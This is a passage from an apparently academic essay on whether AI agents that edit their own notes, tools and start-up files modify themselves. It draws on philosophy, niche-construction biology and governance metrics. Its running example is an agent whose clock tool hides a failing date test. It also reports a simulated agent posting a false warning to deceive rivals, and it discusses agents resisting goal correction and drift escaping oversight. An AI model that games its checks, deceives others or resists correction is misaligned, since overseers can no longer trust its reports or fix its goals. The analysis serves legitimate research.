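The weights-only view also has a philosophical form, which grew out of objections to the extended mind. Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. Clark's answer, they say, would be "Because it was coupled to the mathematician."

They accuse extended-mind theorists of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to conclude that an object is part of a thinker because it interacts closely with the thinker. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle make it contract, but they aren't part of the muscle. If carrying a notebook everywhere, using it often and trusting it made it part of someone's memory, then treating a rock the same way would make the rock part of their memory too.

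Adams and Aizawa think the answer depends on what goes on inside the object. Their main requirement is that thinking involve "non-derived content", meaning states that have a meaning without anyone agreeing on it. A community can decide that a yellow flag means surrender, but not what the firing of a particular group of neurons means. The words in Otto's notebook have meaning only by agreement. They add that brains process information by different principles from DVD players, phones and other tools. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head* they call their position "contingent intracranialism", because it is a claim about how brains and tools happen to work, not about what is possible.

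In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark (2006) replies that the two sides have largely misunderstood each other and that the objections don't defeat the case for the extended mind. Clark has a point. He and Chalmers relied on the parity principle, under which the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because of the job it does, not simply because Otto is coupled to it. Clark has also answered the joke by pointing out that a single brain region wouldn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 on its own either.

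Clark suggested that, despite the differences between brains and tools, a more general description, perhaps in terms of storing and retrieving information, could cover both Otto's notebook and his biological memory. Adams and Aizawa replied that this is only a possibility, and that even if Clark were right, brains would still process information differently from gadgets.

In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. But they think there is a good question behind the accusation, which is when thinking spreads across a coupled system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it means. The billing agent does poorly on this test, since nothing in the pair goes back to check whether the billing code really is fine.

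The philosopher Robert Rupert offers a simpler alternative, that cognition is embedded in its surroundings but does not extend into them. On this view, people depend on notebooks and tools far more than they tend to notice, but the thinking still happens inside the person. This explains how Otto reaches the museum and doesn't require a new definition of mind. Similarly, the billing agent's model would do the thinking, and its files would help. No experiment on the agent's behaviour could decide between the embedded and extended descriptions, because both predict the same actions.

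One part of the objection still holds after Clark's reply: coupling alone is not enough, so anyone who counts the scaffold as part of the agent has to say which role qualifies it. But the objection supports the weights-only view less than it first appears to. Adams and Aizawa designed their requirements for brains, and it is doubtful that a language model meets them, because the words it handles got their meanings from people and it doesn't process information as a brain does. If the weights also fail the requirements, then the requirements give no reason to count the weights, rather than the notes, as part of the agent.

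Self-modification does not require the changed part to be able to think. A robot that fits itself with a longer arm has modified itself, although the arm cannot think. An agent can have parts that are not parts of its mind, and the scaffold may be one of them. Rupert's position also allows that an agent may depend very heavily on outside objects, so an assessor who accepts it still has good reason to read the files.

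### How theorists have defined self-modification

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the best-known formal example. At each step a fixed function $F$, built into the hardware, computes the machine's next state from its current state and its surroundings:

$$s(t) = F\big(s(t-1), Env(t-1)\big)$$

The software $p$ is stored inside the state $s$. Before the machine rewrites any of $p$, it has to prove that doing so now gives higher expected utility than keeping $p$ for the moment, with the chance of finding a better rewrite later. The machine can even change its utility function if it proves that the new one is better by the standard of the old one.

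The fixed-function argument would also apply to the Gödel machine, because $F$ never changes and every rewrite changes the data it reads. If a fixed part like $F$ ruled out self-modification, the Gödel machine would not modify itself, and hardly anyone would accept that. A rewrite can also be small. One of Schmidhuber's simplest examples only changes how the machine divides its time between searching for proofs and acting.

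The billing agent differs from the Gödel machine in a way that supports the weights-only view, however. The Gödel machine can rewrite all of its software, while the agent can't change $\theta$, which determines most of its decisions. Schmidhuber also has a narrower term, "self-modifying policy", that excludes some scaffold edits. He calls a learner's changeable parts its policy, and whatever changes them its learning algorithm. The policy is self-modifying if it contains changeable parts of the learning algorithm, so that the learner can alter how it makes later changes. By this definition, saving the note about UTC is ordinary learning, but editing an agent's instruction on when to save notes would be self-modification. OpenClaw keeps such an instruction in a file that the agent may edit.

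Other definitions depend on what counts as the agent's code. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) studied agents that can rewrite their own code while the environment can only read it. In their companion paper on the delusion box, the environment can also write the code, which defines the agent entirely, and each action includes a description of the agent that will act next. For a language-model agent, the definition fits both sides' readings of "code", either as the weights and the program that runs them or as everything that will determine the next action, including $\Sigma$.

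*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) treats a real agent's memory as part of its environment, which fits the weights-only view. Orseau and Ring also found that it is hard to get guarantees about whether memories can be trusted, even with infinite computing power.

Everitt and colleagues offer the most explicit definition. Each action has two components:

$$a_t = (\check a_t, p_{t+1})$$

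Each action has two parts. The first, $\check a_t$, is an ordinary act in the world. The second is the name of the policy that the agent will use at the next step, and a fixed function turns names into policies. If the agent chooses its current policy again, it does not modify itself. The paper suggests that the names could be computer programs and the fixed function an interpreter, so in this model an agent can modify itself constantly while its interpreter stays fixed. Accidents can also count, as in the paper's example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer.

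The billing agent fits this model in two ways. If $\Sigma$ is the name, and the frozen model and its computer turn it into a policy, then each of the three edits modified the agent. If the files are part of the world, each edit was an ordinary act whose effects the agent later observed. The mathematics allows both readings, so somebody has to draw the boundary between agent and world before using it.

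Where the boundary goes can affect how an agent plans. Everitt and colleagues compare two ways of valuing an action $a$ after a history $h$, which in simplified notation are:

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}\big[u + \gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\big], \qquad Q^{\text{realistic}}(ha) = \mathbb{E}\big[u + \gamma V^{\pi'}(hae)\big]$$

Here $u$ is the utility of the next step by the agent's current standards, $e$ is what it observes next, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The two formulas differ only in whether they use $\pi$, the agent's current policy, or $\pi'$, the policy it will have after the action. The ignorant agent assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, so it is indifferent between a harmless rewrite of itself and a ruinous one, and may make either. The realistic agent takes the change into account. Everitt and colleagues proved that if it starts out optimal, every policy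 it adopts will keep acting optimally by its original utility function. They also describe a third agent, which judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. It does best by adopting one that assigns maximum utility to every outcome.

An agent that treated a note as an ordinary file would make the ignorant agent's mistake. It would count the minutes the note saves but overlook that the note will stop it from investigating. The theorem about realistic agents is only partly reassuring, because it assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly and knows what its modifications will do. Such an agent would also resist attempts to correct its goals.

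Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, come close to reversing the weights-only view. Classical learning theory already allows a system's parameters to change while its learning method stays fixed, and they treat this as the ordinary case. They class external memory and retrieval as partial self-modification, and reserve the full term for agents that can rewrite any aspect of their design. Their main result concerns the sets of input-output rules that a learner could come to choose from through its own edits. Guarantees that it can learn from a limited sample, whatever the source of the data, survive if and only if

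$$\sup_{H \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{reach}}} \mathrm{VC}(H) < \infty$$

where the VC dimension is the largest number of examples that a set of rules can label in every possible way. A change in architecture matters only through the rules it makes available. The theorem is about systems that are still learning, so it doesn't apply directly to a frozen model. But it supports asking what an edit makes possible instead of where the edit is stored, which is also the reason for asking how large $\Pi_\theta$ is.

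*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) questions the boundary between an agent and its environment. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game through a screen and a controller, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging. Emmy is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, has no well-defined input and output channels, and can alter herself by acting on those surroundings. A frozen model taken alone resembles Alexei, because everything reaches it through the context window. The billing agent is more like Emmy, because it can run commands on the computer that holds its own notes and tools.

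They write that for an agent like Emmy, "the future self is not privileged". It is one more part of the environment, and making tools, building successors and learning are all ways of improving. They therefore accept much of what the triviality argument treats as absurd, namely that there is no sharp line between acting on the world and modifying oneself. The practical problem is then whether the agent that acts next will still do what the earlier one was supposed to do. For the billing agent, that problem is the same whether the files are part of the agent or part of the world.

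## The view that agents build a niche that shapes them in turn

If the billing agent's files are part of its environment, not part of the agent, then it has spent three sessions changing the environment it will work in next. Biologists' theory of niche construction describes how organisms change their environment and so change the natural selection acting on them, or on others that live there. Applied to an AI agent, the theory suggests a third answer, that the agent hasn't modified itself but has built surroundings that now shape what it does.

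### Lewontin's equations and the beaver's dam

A conventional account of adaptation treats the environment as given. The climate cools for its own reasons, and over many generations the animals grow thicker fur. With $O$ for the organism and $E$ for the environment, this is

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = f(O, E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = g(E)$$

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin argued in the early 1980s that the second equation leaves something out, because organisms change the places they live in. The corrected pair is

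$$\frac{dO}{dt} = f(O, E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = g(O, E)$$

With the extra $O$, nobody can predict the environment first and then work out how the organism will adapt to it. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* explains that a good fit between the two can arise because selection changes the organism or because the organism changes its environment. Behaviour can also weaken selection. For example, *Anolis* lizards in cold places seek out warm spots, which partly cancels the selection for a body that works better in the cold.

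John Odling-Smee coined the term "niche construction" in 1988 and, according to *Diversity and its causes*, developed Lewontin's equations into a formal theory. His 2003 book with Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman made the idea widely known among biologists. An online guide from the University of St Andrews, which defends the theory, gives two tests for niche construction. An organism must significantly change environmental conditions, and the change must alter the selection acting on some recipient. A third test, whether the recipient evolves detectably in response, determines whether the niche construction has affected evolution.

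A beaver's dam turns a stretch of stream into a pond. The pond can outlast its builders, especially if later beavers keep repairing the dam, so young beavers grow up in conditions their ancestors made. Odling-Smee called this ecological inheritance. Parents pass on genes by copying them, whereas a pond only has to persist to be inherited, and it affects the fish as well as the beavers. An orb spider's web also changes the spider's surroundings, but it isn't ecological inheritance because it doesn't last long enough to affect later generations.

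Most such legacies fade. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, simulated populations whose members could improve or spoil the places they lived in. In generation $g$, the built part of a place was

$$b^{g} = \gamma\, b^{g-1} + \sum_k a_k^{g}$$

where $a_k$ is the contribution of each individual that reproduced there and $\gamma$ is the share of earlier changes that remains. They set $\gamma$ to 0.5, so only an eighth of a change was left after three generations. Some populations spoiled a place until nothing could live there, moved out, and returned once the damage had decayed. For a text file, $\gamma$ is 1 unless somebody edits it. The billing agent's note will read the same after a thousand sessions, so if it is wrong, waiting won't help.

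The St Andrews guide also covers organisms that change only their own experience of the environment, as penguins do when they huddle for warmth. The agent's clock tool is similar because it hides the failure without changing the invoices. Like the lizards, the agent has removed a pressure, in this case to find out what is wrong with the dates.

### Shared resources and Otto's notebook

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2010 that niche construction is a more helpful framework for understanding human thinking than the extended mind. People build much of what they think with, including written language, calendars and telescopes. Sterelny regards this as niche construction that supports thinking, or scaffolding in a broader sense than the term has in software. As a comparison, cooking does some of the work of digestion, but few people would call a saucepan part of the digestive system.

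Sterelny treats Otto's notebook as a limiting case of the extended mind, though he doesn't think the extended mind is false. The notebook lies at the far end of three scales: how much the user can trust the resource, how closely user and resource have adapted to each other, and how few other people use it. Even Otto, if rational, wouldn't risk much on an entry alone, because a competitor could steal the notebook or add false entries.

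In Sterelny's view, the most important resources are those that each generation provides collectively for the next, and these are far from Otto's end of the scales. A theatre company shows why it is difficult to count such support as part of a mind. Each actor gets through the play with help from the script, the stage and the other actors. If everything that supported an actor's thinking were part of that actor's mind, each actor's mind would have to include the other actors.

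The same thing happens when ten agents load one shared instruction file. If the file is part of each agent, all ten overlap. It is simpler to say that any agent editing the file changes the surroundings of all ten. The billing agent's note and a comment above the date test would also change the surroundings, so nobody has to decide which of them falls inside $\Sigma$.

A private notes folder that loads automatically and that the agent trusts without checking is still close to Otto's case. So the extended mind may describe that folder reasonably well, even if it describes a shared skill library poorly. The two traditions are also compatible. According to *What is the extension of the extended mind?*, Clark, writing with Robert Wilson, endorsed Lewontin's approach and the theories of niche construction that grew out of it.

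### What plays the organism

*Substrate-Agnostic 3x* (2026) argues that ecological inheritance depends on the information in the changed environment, not on what the organisms that changed it are made of. For a coding agent, the obvious choice is to treat the frozen model $\theta$ as the organism and everything it can write to, including $\Sigma$ and the company's code, as the environment. Each session is then a generation that starts with the same weights and inherits the files that earlier sessions left. This inheritance can also cross species. If the company switches to another developer's model and keeps the folder, the new model inherits the note about UTC without having run the test.

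With these roles, Lewontin's equations become

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 0, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = g(\theta, E)$$

Unlike the organism in the conventional picture, which does all the adapting, the agent here does none. Its weights are identical in every session, so there is no variation between sessions for selection to act on. Selection can act only on the agent's products, and what happens to them differs between notes, tools and training data.

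**Notes for the next session.** *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a debugging assistant without memory that retries on Monday the fix that crashed the build on Friday. An assistant with memory avoids repeating the failed fix, and the paper calls such an agent "self-evolving". But this is learning by a single agent, since no variants are competing and none leaves more copies than another. The saved note passes the first St Andrews test but fails the second, so strictly it isn't niche construction.

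The weights also limit this kind of learning. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) shows in a simplified mathematical setting that text in the context window does not add to the distinctions a frozen model can draw. A note can still indicate which of those distinctions to use.

**Tools kept because they scored well.** Selection comes in when an agent keeps some tools and drops others according to their results. *Skill-V* (2026) describes something close to this. Its agent attempts a batch of tasks, each of which ends in success or failure, and then updates its skill library:

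$$\mathcal{L}_{m+1} = \text{Update}(\mathcal{L}_m, \mathcal{D}_m)$$

$\mathcal{L}_m$ is the current version of the library, and $\mathcal{D}_m$ records the tasks, the agent's actions and the outcomes. The update can add a skill, revise one or leave the library alone. Revisions can respond to particular failures, unlike blind mutations, so the process mixes selection with learning.

For this to be niche construction, an earlier tool has to change which later ones succeed. Suppose the billing agent then tries two repairs to the date code. Repair A converts time zones correctly, while repair B assumes UTC and runs a little faster. On a computer set to New York time, A passes the test and B fails, so the agent keeps A. If the agent tests them through its clock tool, both pass, and it keeps B because it is faster. The clock tool changes which repair the agent keeps without altering either one.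 The population of tools and repairs is what evolves, and the model is part of the environment they have to suit.

**Text that trains later models.** Agents write code and documentation, some of which becomes public, and developers train new models on public text. What earlier agents wrote can then change the weights of later models, so both of Lewontin's equations apply. Training a model on this text is learning rather than selection, because it adjusts one set of weights to predict the text better. Selection happens when developers build on some models and abandon others.

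According to Dalla Riva, this counts as Darwinian only if new models inherit from old ones with modifications and a model's success in use raises its chance of being a starting point for further training. Real development fits these conditions only loosely, because engineers make changes on purpose and laboratories copy from one another. Dalla Riva considers the assumptions of the full mathematical theory more plausible in small experimental populations than in the commercial market. The loop is tighter when developers train a model together with its own growing skill library, as in the methods that *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (2026) examines.

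### What AI researchers have measured

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to coding agents. They call Claude Code a niche constructor because it reshapes the code it works on and so creates new possibilities for its own later work. They say the same of OpenClaw agents that pass skills to robots, and of AI-written improvements to the software that trains models. The category therefore includes both an agent learning from its own files and changes to future training.

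They offer only the comparison. They report that Claude Code's longest uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, but this doesn't show whether the agent's changes to code affect its later sessions. They do usefully distinguish niche construction, which changes a system's operating environment, from recursive self-improvement, which would require systems to modify their own architectures and objectives. In their judgement, no system had done that by March 2026. By this standard, the billing agent has not modified itself. An agent that rewrites its control code is harder to classify, because "architecture" could mean the design of the model or of the whole system.

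Dalla Riva describes model-written text in training data as a niche-construction problem, because later models may be faithful to a world that earlier models partly made. Modelling this would require joining the equations for a population of models to equations for the world they describe, which Dalla Riva does not attempt. The paper's experiments test selection without this feedback, since the models wrote none of the text they trained on. Dalla Riva trained tiny models on Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets, and treated the share of code with intact brackets in a model's training data as an inherited trait. Models that were better at predicting code with intact brackets than scrambled code were more likely to become parents. Over 25 generations, selection raised the average share from 0.47 to 0.89.

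*TerraLingua* (2026) measures what happens when language-model agents inherit one another's writing. Each simulated world began with 20 agents on a grid, where they had to find food. All the agents ran on the same frozen model. An agent lived for at most 100 steps and could reproduce, and its offspring inherited its personality scores with random changes. Agents could also leave texts on the grid that remained after they died. The researchers ran five worlds in which agents could read these texts, and five in which they could write them but never see them again.

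| | Agents could read the texts | Agents could not |
|---|---|---|
| Average survival of the population, in steps | 1,671 | 2,251 |
| Average texts written per agent | 5.31 | 3.29 |

Agents were less altruistic and most aggressive when they could not read, according to the Claude models that labelled the logs. But one agent posted a false warning that food was sparse in the south, and according to its recorded reasoning, it did so to keep others out of its way.

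Inherited texts therefore changed behaviour while the weights stayed fixed. They did not help the populations survive longer, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the extra mental load of reading. With only five runs of each kind, some of the difference in survival could be chance. The figures also don't show whether the texts changed which personalities spread, the response that the third St Andrews test requires.

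In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, Sharma (2026) looked for an evolutionary response in much simpler simulated agents, which have no language model. The agents could use energy to release a chemical into their surroundings. In a sham version, they used the same energy but the program discarded the chemical, so any difference between the versions had to come from the changed surroundings. Sharma ran 20 simulations of 50,000 generations each. The chemical built up in the real version, but the agents' behaviour was equally complex in both, at 0.068 on the same measure, and a second measure of complexity did not grow in either. This suggests that agents can alter their environment without evolving in response.

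Sharma limits this result to agents with a rigid genetic code, and preliminary runs with a more flexible code did show growth in complexity. The method would also work for coding agents. One group could write and read notes as usual, while another put the same effort into writing notes but had the scaffold replace them with irrelevant text of the same length. Any difference in their later work would have to come from the content of the notes.

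### The dispute among biologists

Biologists agree that organisms change their surroundings but disagree about whether this needs its own theory. Richard Dawkins regards a beaver's dam as an extended phenotype, an adaptation outside the animal's body. Genes for building good dams spread for the same reason as genes for good teeth, so ordinary natural selection already explains the dam. The 2003 book went much further, calling niche construction a second major participant in evolution, after natural selection. Manning and Godfray (2004), in *Niche Markets*, described the book as advocacy and its claims as bold.

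In *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), four sceptics and one defender, Laland, tried to identify where they disagreed. The sceptics count something as an evolutionary process only if it changes gene frequencies, and they recognize four such processes: natural selection, random drift, mutation and migration. They do not see how niche construction could change gene frequencies except through these. Laland's side also counts anything that systematically biases the direction or speed of evolution. All five agreed that the sceptics' view is probably the majority view.

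Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, object that organisms and their environments can influence each other without both adapting. Selection favours traits that raise an organism's fitness. Beavers change a river valley when they move in, but no comparable process makes the valley better at anything.

Defenders of niche construction answer that the extended phenotype is too narrow because it includes only biological adaptations. By-products and acquired knowledge can also alter selection. Dairy farming, for example, is not a biological adaptation, but once people kept cattle, selection favoured adults who could digest milk. A changed environment can also keep affecting later generations after its builders have died. These are good reasons to study niche construction, though a sceptic can accept all of them and still say that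 the evolutionary change comes from natural selection.

### Whether the criticism applies to agents

Dawkins's description suits an agent's habits but not the contents of its notes. If a model regularly writes useful notes, that is probably because of its training, and a developer who wants to change the habit should start there. But the contents depend on the failures that each copy of the agent happens to meet, so the defenders are right that acquired knowledge needs separate attention.

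The sceptics' argument about gene frequencies also has a counterpart for AI agents. Saving a note or keeping a tool doesn't change the model's weights, and by itself doesn't affect which models developers build on. By the sceptics' standard, neither is an evolutionary process acting on the model. This objection is weaker for training data than for dams, because text in a training set changes the weights directly, while a pond can affect which beavers survive and breed but can't change their genes.

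Fromhage and Houston's point favours counting a tool library as part of the agent after all. The library can become better at something, because the agent keeps the changes that raise its success rate, and in that respect it is more like an organ than a river valley. The niche description works better for a shared codebase or public text, which many agents and people change for their own purposes.

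The choice affects what an assessor would inspect. Someone who counts only the scaffold as part of the agent would read its notes and tools, but could miss a comment in the billing code or a shared file that another team's agent had edited. The niche view includes these, along with nearly everything else the agent has touched, so it needs a way to separate the changes that matter from those that don't. The St Andrews tests suggest checking whether anything that came later behaved differently because of the change.

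## The view that self-modification comes in degrees

Each of the views so far depends on a boundary between the agent and its surroundings, and people disagree about where that boundary lies. On the fourth view, self-modification is a matter of degree, so the billing agent modified itself slightly when it saved the note about UTC and would modify itself far more by retraining its own model. It is hard to say what makes one edit a larger modification than another.

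### Five layers

A detailed attempt comes from Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, which appeared in April and gained a second experiment in May. It divides a persistent agent into five layers:

- **Pretraining** gives the model its basic abilities.
- **Post-training** is further training that shapes its habits, including what it refuses to do.
- **Self-description** covers files that tell the agent who it is and how to behave, such as OpenClaw's persona file.
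- **Memory** covers stored notes and the means of deciding what to keep.
- **Runtime weight changes** happen when the agent's own behaviour feeds into further training.

The developer set the billing agent's two training layers, and its runtime weight layer is inactive. The agent's note belongs to the memory layer. The line it added to its start-up instructions fits the self-description layer only loosely, because it concerns a test rather than the agent's character.

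Tallam is most concerned about "compositional drift", in which many edits, each reasonable at the time, add up to behaviour that nobody approved. The billing agent is a small example.

### The governance-load formula

Every layer $\ell$ gets four scores between 0 and 1. They are its rate of change $\mu$, its observability $o$ (how easily people can inspect it), its reversibility $r$, and its downstream coupling $c$ (how strongly it affects later behaviour). The formula combines them into a "governance load", a rough measure of how hard the layer is to oversee:

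$$g_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell\, c_\ell\,(1-r_\ell)}{o_\ell+\varepsilon}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$, set to 0.05, stops the result from exploding when a layer is almost invisible. Tallam fills in these values:

| Layer | $\mu$ | $c$ | $r$ | $o$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
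| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Runtime weight changes | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

For memory, the calculation is

$$g = \frac{0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.65}{0.55+0.05} = \frac{0.364}{0.60} \approx 0.61$$

and for self-description it is

$$g = \frac{1.00 \times 0.50 \times 0.05}{1.00+0.05} = \frac{0.025}{1.05} \approx 0.02$$

By this measure, memory is about 25 times harder to oversee than self-description, even though self-description changes faster. Most of the gap comes from reversibility, since the term $1-r$ is 13 times larger for memory and the other three scores together contribute only a factor of two.

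Nobody measured these values. Tallam calls them heuristic and offers the formula as a way of thinking, not a calibrated scale. Rates of change, at least, would be easy to measure. Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026) followed three agents on Discord for 22 days and 335 sessions, and counted 707 edits to their text files and 71 writes to their long-term memory files, or about one long-term memory write every five sessions. The formula doesn't define which rate counts as 1, so it's unclear whether this rate corresponds to a $\mu$ of 0.70.

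### The ratchet experiment

Suppose the company's owner notices the line in the billing agent's start-up instructions and deletes it. The note and the clock tool are still there, so the agent may well keep running the test through the tool. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem, where an edit in one layer spreads to others and undoing the original edit no longer undoes its effects.

Hysteresis is the share of a behavioural change that remains after somebody has undone its visible cause. If $D$ is the total drift between an earlier state $x_{t_0}$ and a later one $x_{t_1}$, and $R_k$ restores the layers down to depth $k$ but leaves the deeper ones alone, then

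$$H_k = \frac{D\big(x_{t_0}, R_k(x_{t_1})\big)}{D(x_{t_0}, x_{t_1})+\varepsilon}$$

A value of 0 means the repair worked completely, and 1 means it achieved nothing. Other papers use "hysteresis" differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal in which high hysteresis is a good sign, because a stable system resists disturbance. *CrystalMem* (2026) uses the word for capability that fails to come back. After researchers cut agents' memory stores to a quarter of their size and then restored the space, four existing memory methods recovered only 71% to 89% of their earlier performance.

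To estimate hysteresis, Tallam gave GPT-4.1-mini one of two self-descriptions. The baseline's instructions were to be careful and thorough, ask clarifying questions when the stakes were meaningful, and be open about what it did not know. The edited version's instructions were to be concise and decisive and keep caveats to a minimum. In two of the four conditions, the agent also had memories acquired under the edited description. These came from repeated messages in which a user said, for instance, that the team hated long analysis and valued speed over completeness. The scaffold determined whether to store each exchange.

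All four versions then faced five tasks with no obvious right answer:

- whether to roll out a security patch when information about its effects was incomplete
- what to do about an odd-looking payment just small enough to escape manual review
- what to tell a customer after a possible data breach
- whether to approve a contract with one vague clause
- whether to release a barely tested fix

A larger model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers on five scales from 1 to 7. These were the average scores:

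| Condition | Description | Memories | Action bias | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Edited trait | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Careful | None | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Decisive | None | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Decisive | Yes | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Careful | Yes | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

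"Edited trait" measures how far an answer showed the concise, decisive style. Restoring the careful description brought it down from 7.0 to 5.4, when a full return would have meant 2.0:

$$\hat H = \frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0} = 0.68$$

About two-thirds of the shift survived. The last column also shows this, because the reverted agent's answers no longer fitted the description it carried. Tallam connects this with a distinction in Perrier and Bennett (2026), *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*. The parts of an agent's identity can all be present somewhere in its context without acting together when it makes a decision.

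### How much the 0.68 can carry

The figure comes from five tasks, one generating model and a judge from the same company. Every average in the table is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be if each task had been answered once. In that case, scoring one reverted answer a point lower would have changed the ratio by 0.04. The choice of scale matters more, since the same calculation gives 0.65 for action bias and 0.94 for thoroughness.

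A bigger problem is that the memories recorded a user asking for speed and few caveats, and one of the messages began "please remember". An agent that received those requests but kept the careful description throughout might also have become more decisive, and the experiment didn't test this. The 0.68 may therefore measure how well the agent remembered its user's wishes, which is the purpose of memory, rather than how much of the edit's effect remained after the edit was undone.

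The experiment added in May uses neither the judge nor the leading memories. Tallam used GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, ten tasks, and a fixed set of 50 bland technical questions and answers as the memory, for a total of 240 responses. A separate model converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Tallam measured drift as the distance from the matching control response. The hysteresis ratios were 0.78 and 0.80. But the reverted agents had drifted about as far as agents that had the edited description and no memory (0.149 against 0.153 for GPT-4o-mini, and 0.145 against 0.130 for Claude Haiku). Perhaps the memories preserved the edit, or perhaps any 50 items in the context window move a response that far. Tallam acknowledges that the data can't separate these explanations and plans a larger study to do so.

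One experiment with a better control suggests that the content of memories matters more than their amount. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models either neutral memories about a user's private life or memories of the same length and format that showed a trait such as impatience. The models then chose settings for an unrelated professional task. Memories showing impatience or thrift shifted 38% to 83% of the critical settings in a worse direction, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. They also did not test whether an edit to an agent's description leaves such memories behind.

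In another case, restoring the description worked. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an OpenClaw agent called Paul that had begun to refer to Paul as somebody else. The cause was a fault in the gateway, which supplied the persona when a session started but left it out of every later turn. In tests that reproduced the fault after automated check-in messages, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, compared with none of 20 when the persona was always present. Restoring the persona repaired 10 of 10 sessions, and did so within a single conversation in 5 of 5.

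The two results are compatible. Paul's remaining history consisted largely of routine checks, which didn't conflict with the restored persona, whereas the memories in the ratchet experiment contradicted the restored description. So hysteresis probably depends on whether what remains conflicts with what is restored. Hysteresis can also be hard to detect. When Fraile Navarro tested agents that seemed to have recovered through conversation alone, only 1 of 18 still spoke as Paul, compared with all 17 of the agents whose persona had never gone missing.

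A frozen model has no hysteresis of its own. Tallam points out that if somebody restores the description and also clears the memory, the model receives the same input as before, so any remaining difference is random variation. Lasting changes are either in files that nobody reverted or in the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns, for example, that an agent restored to an earlier state may send the same payment twice.

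The experiment also shows that the formula is ambiguous about reversibility. Self-description scores 0.95, which makes sense if reversibility means restoring the file. Memory scores only 0.35, although a memory file can be restored from a backup just as exactly, so its score seems to measure whether the effects can be undone. If self-description were also scored by its effects, a hysteresis of 0.68 would put $r$ at 0.32 and raise its governance load from 0.02 to 0.32. The ranking would stay the same, but most of the gap between the two layers would disappear.

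### The missing layers: tools and control code

This scheme has no separate layer for two of the four parts of a scaffold. The billing agent's clock tool isn't a memory or a self-description, and neither is a script that decides which subagents to launch. This is a serious gap for coding agents, since they mostly write tools and scripts.

Adding a layer for control code would require four new scores, a way to measure drift, and a place in the order from shallow to deep. The drift measure $D$ depends on how far apart two versions of a layer are. Comparing text works badly for code, where changing one character can reverse a test, so a usable measure would have to run both versions and compare what they do. Placing the layer is also difficult, because control code can decide which memories the model sees and which model the agent calls. That puts it above memory in one sense and below it in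 another. The existing order is already awkward because it begins and ends with weights.

Assessors could disagree about the scores. For example, suppose control code changes rarely ($\mu = 0.2$) and affects everything ($c = 1$). One assessor might think the code is easy to read and restore, and set both $o$ and $r$ to 0.9, which gives a load of 0.02. Another might think that few people will understand what a long script does and that its effects linger, and set $o = 0.5$ and $r = 0.4$, which gives 0.22. These numbers are invented, but both sets are defensible, and the resulting loads differ by a factor of about ten.

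Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, suggest a different test of degree, which handles tools more naturally. They ask whether an edit enlarges the set of changes that the agent can reach. Extra search within a fixed set-up doesn't enlarge it. Retraining can, and can also raise the limit on what the agent could ever achieve. Rewriting the scaffold comes between the two. Their comparison is with a craftsman whose hands stay the same while the workshop improves. If $\eta_t$ is the gain in quality from round $t$, $V(z_0)$ is the quality of the first draft and $V^*(\theta)$ is the best result possible with any scaffold the model could build, then

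$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le V^*(\theta) - V(z_0)$$

A frozen model therefore limits how much the agent can improve, but the agent may still improve a great deal, and unevenly, within that limit. They hypothesize that rewriting the scaffold enlarges the reachable set. They describe an experiment that would test this by varying the scaffold while keeping the model fixed, but have not run it.

In their example, an agent writes a script that isolates tests, then reuses the script to try patches it couldn't check before. The billing agent's tool is nearly the same kind of script, but it stops the agent from telling a good repair to the date code from a bad one. So an edit can be large in degree and still leave the agent worse off.

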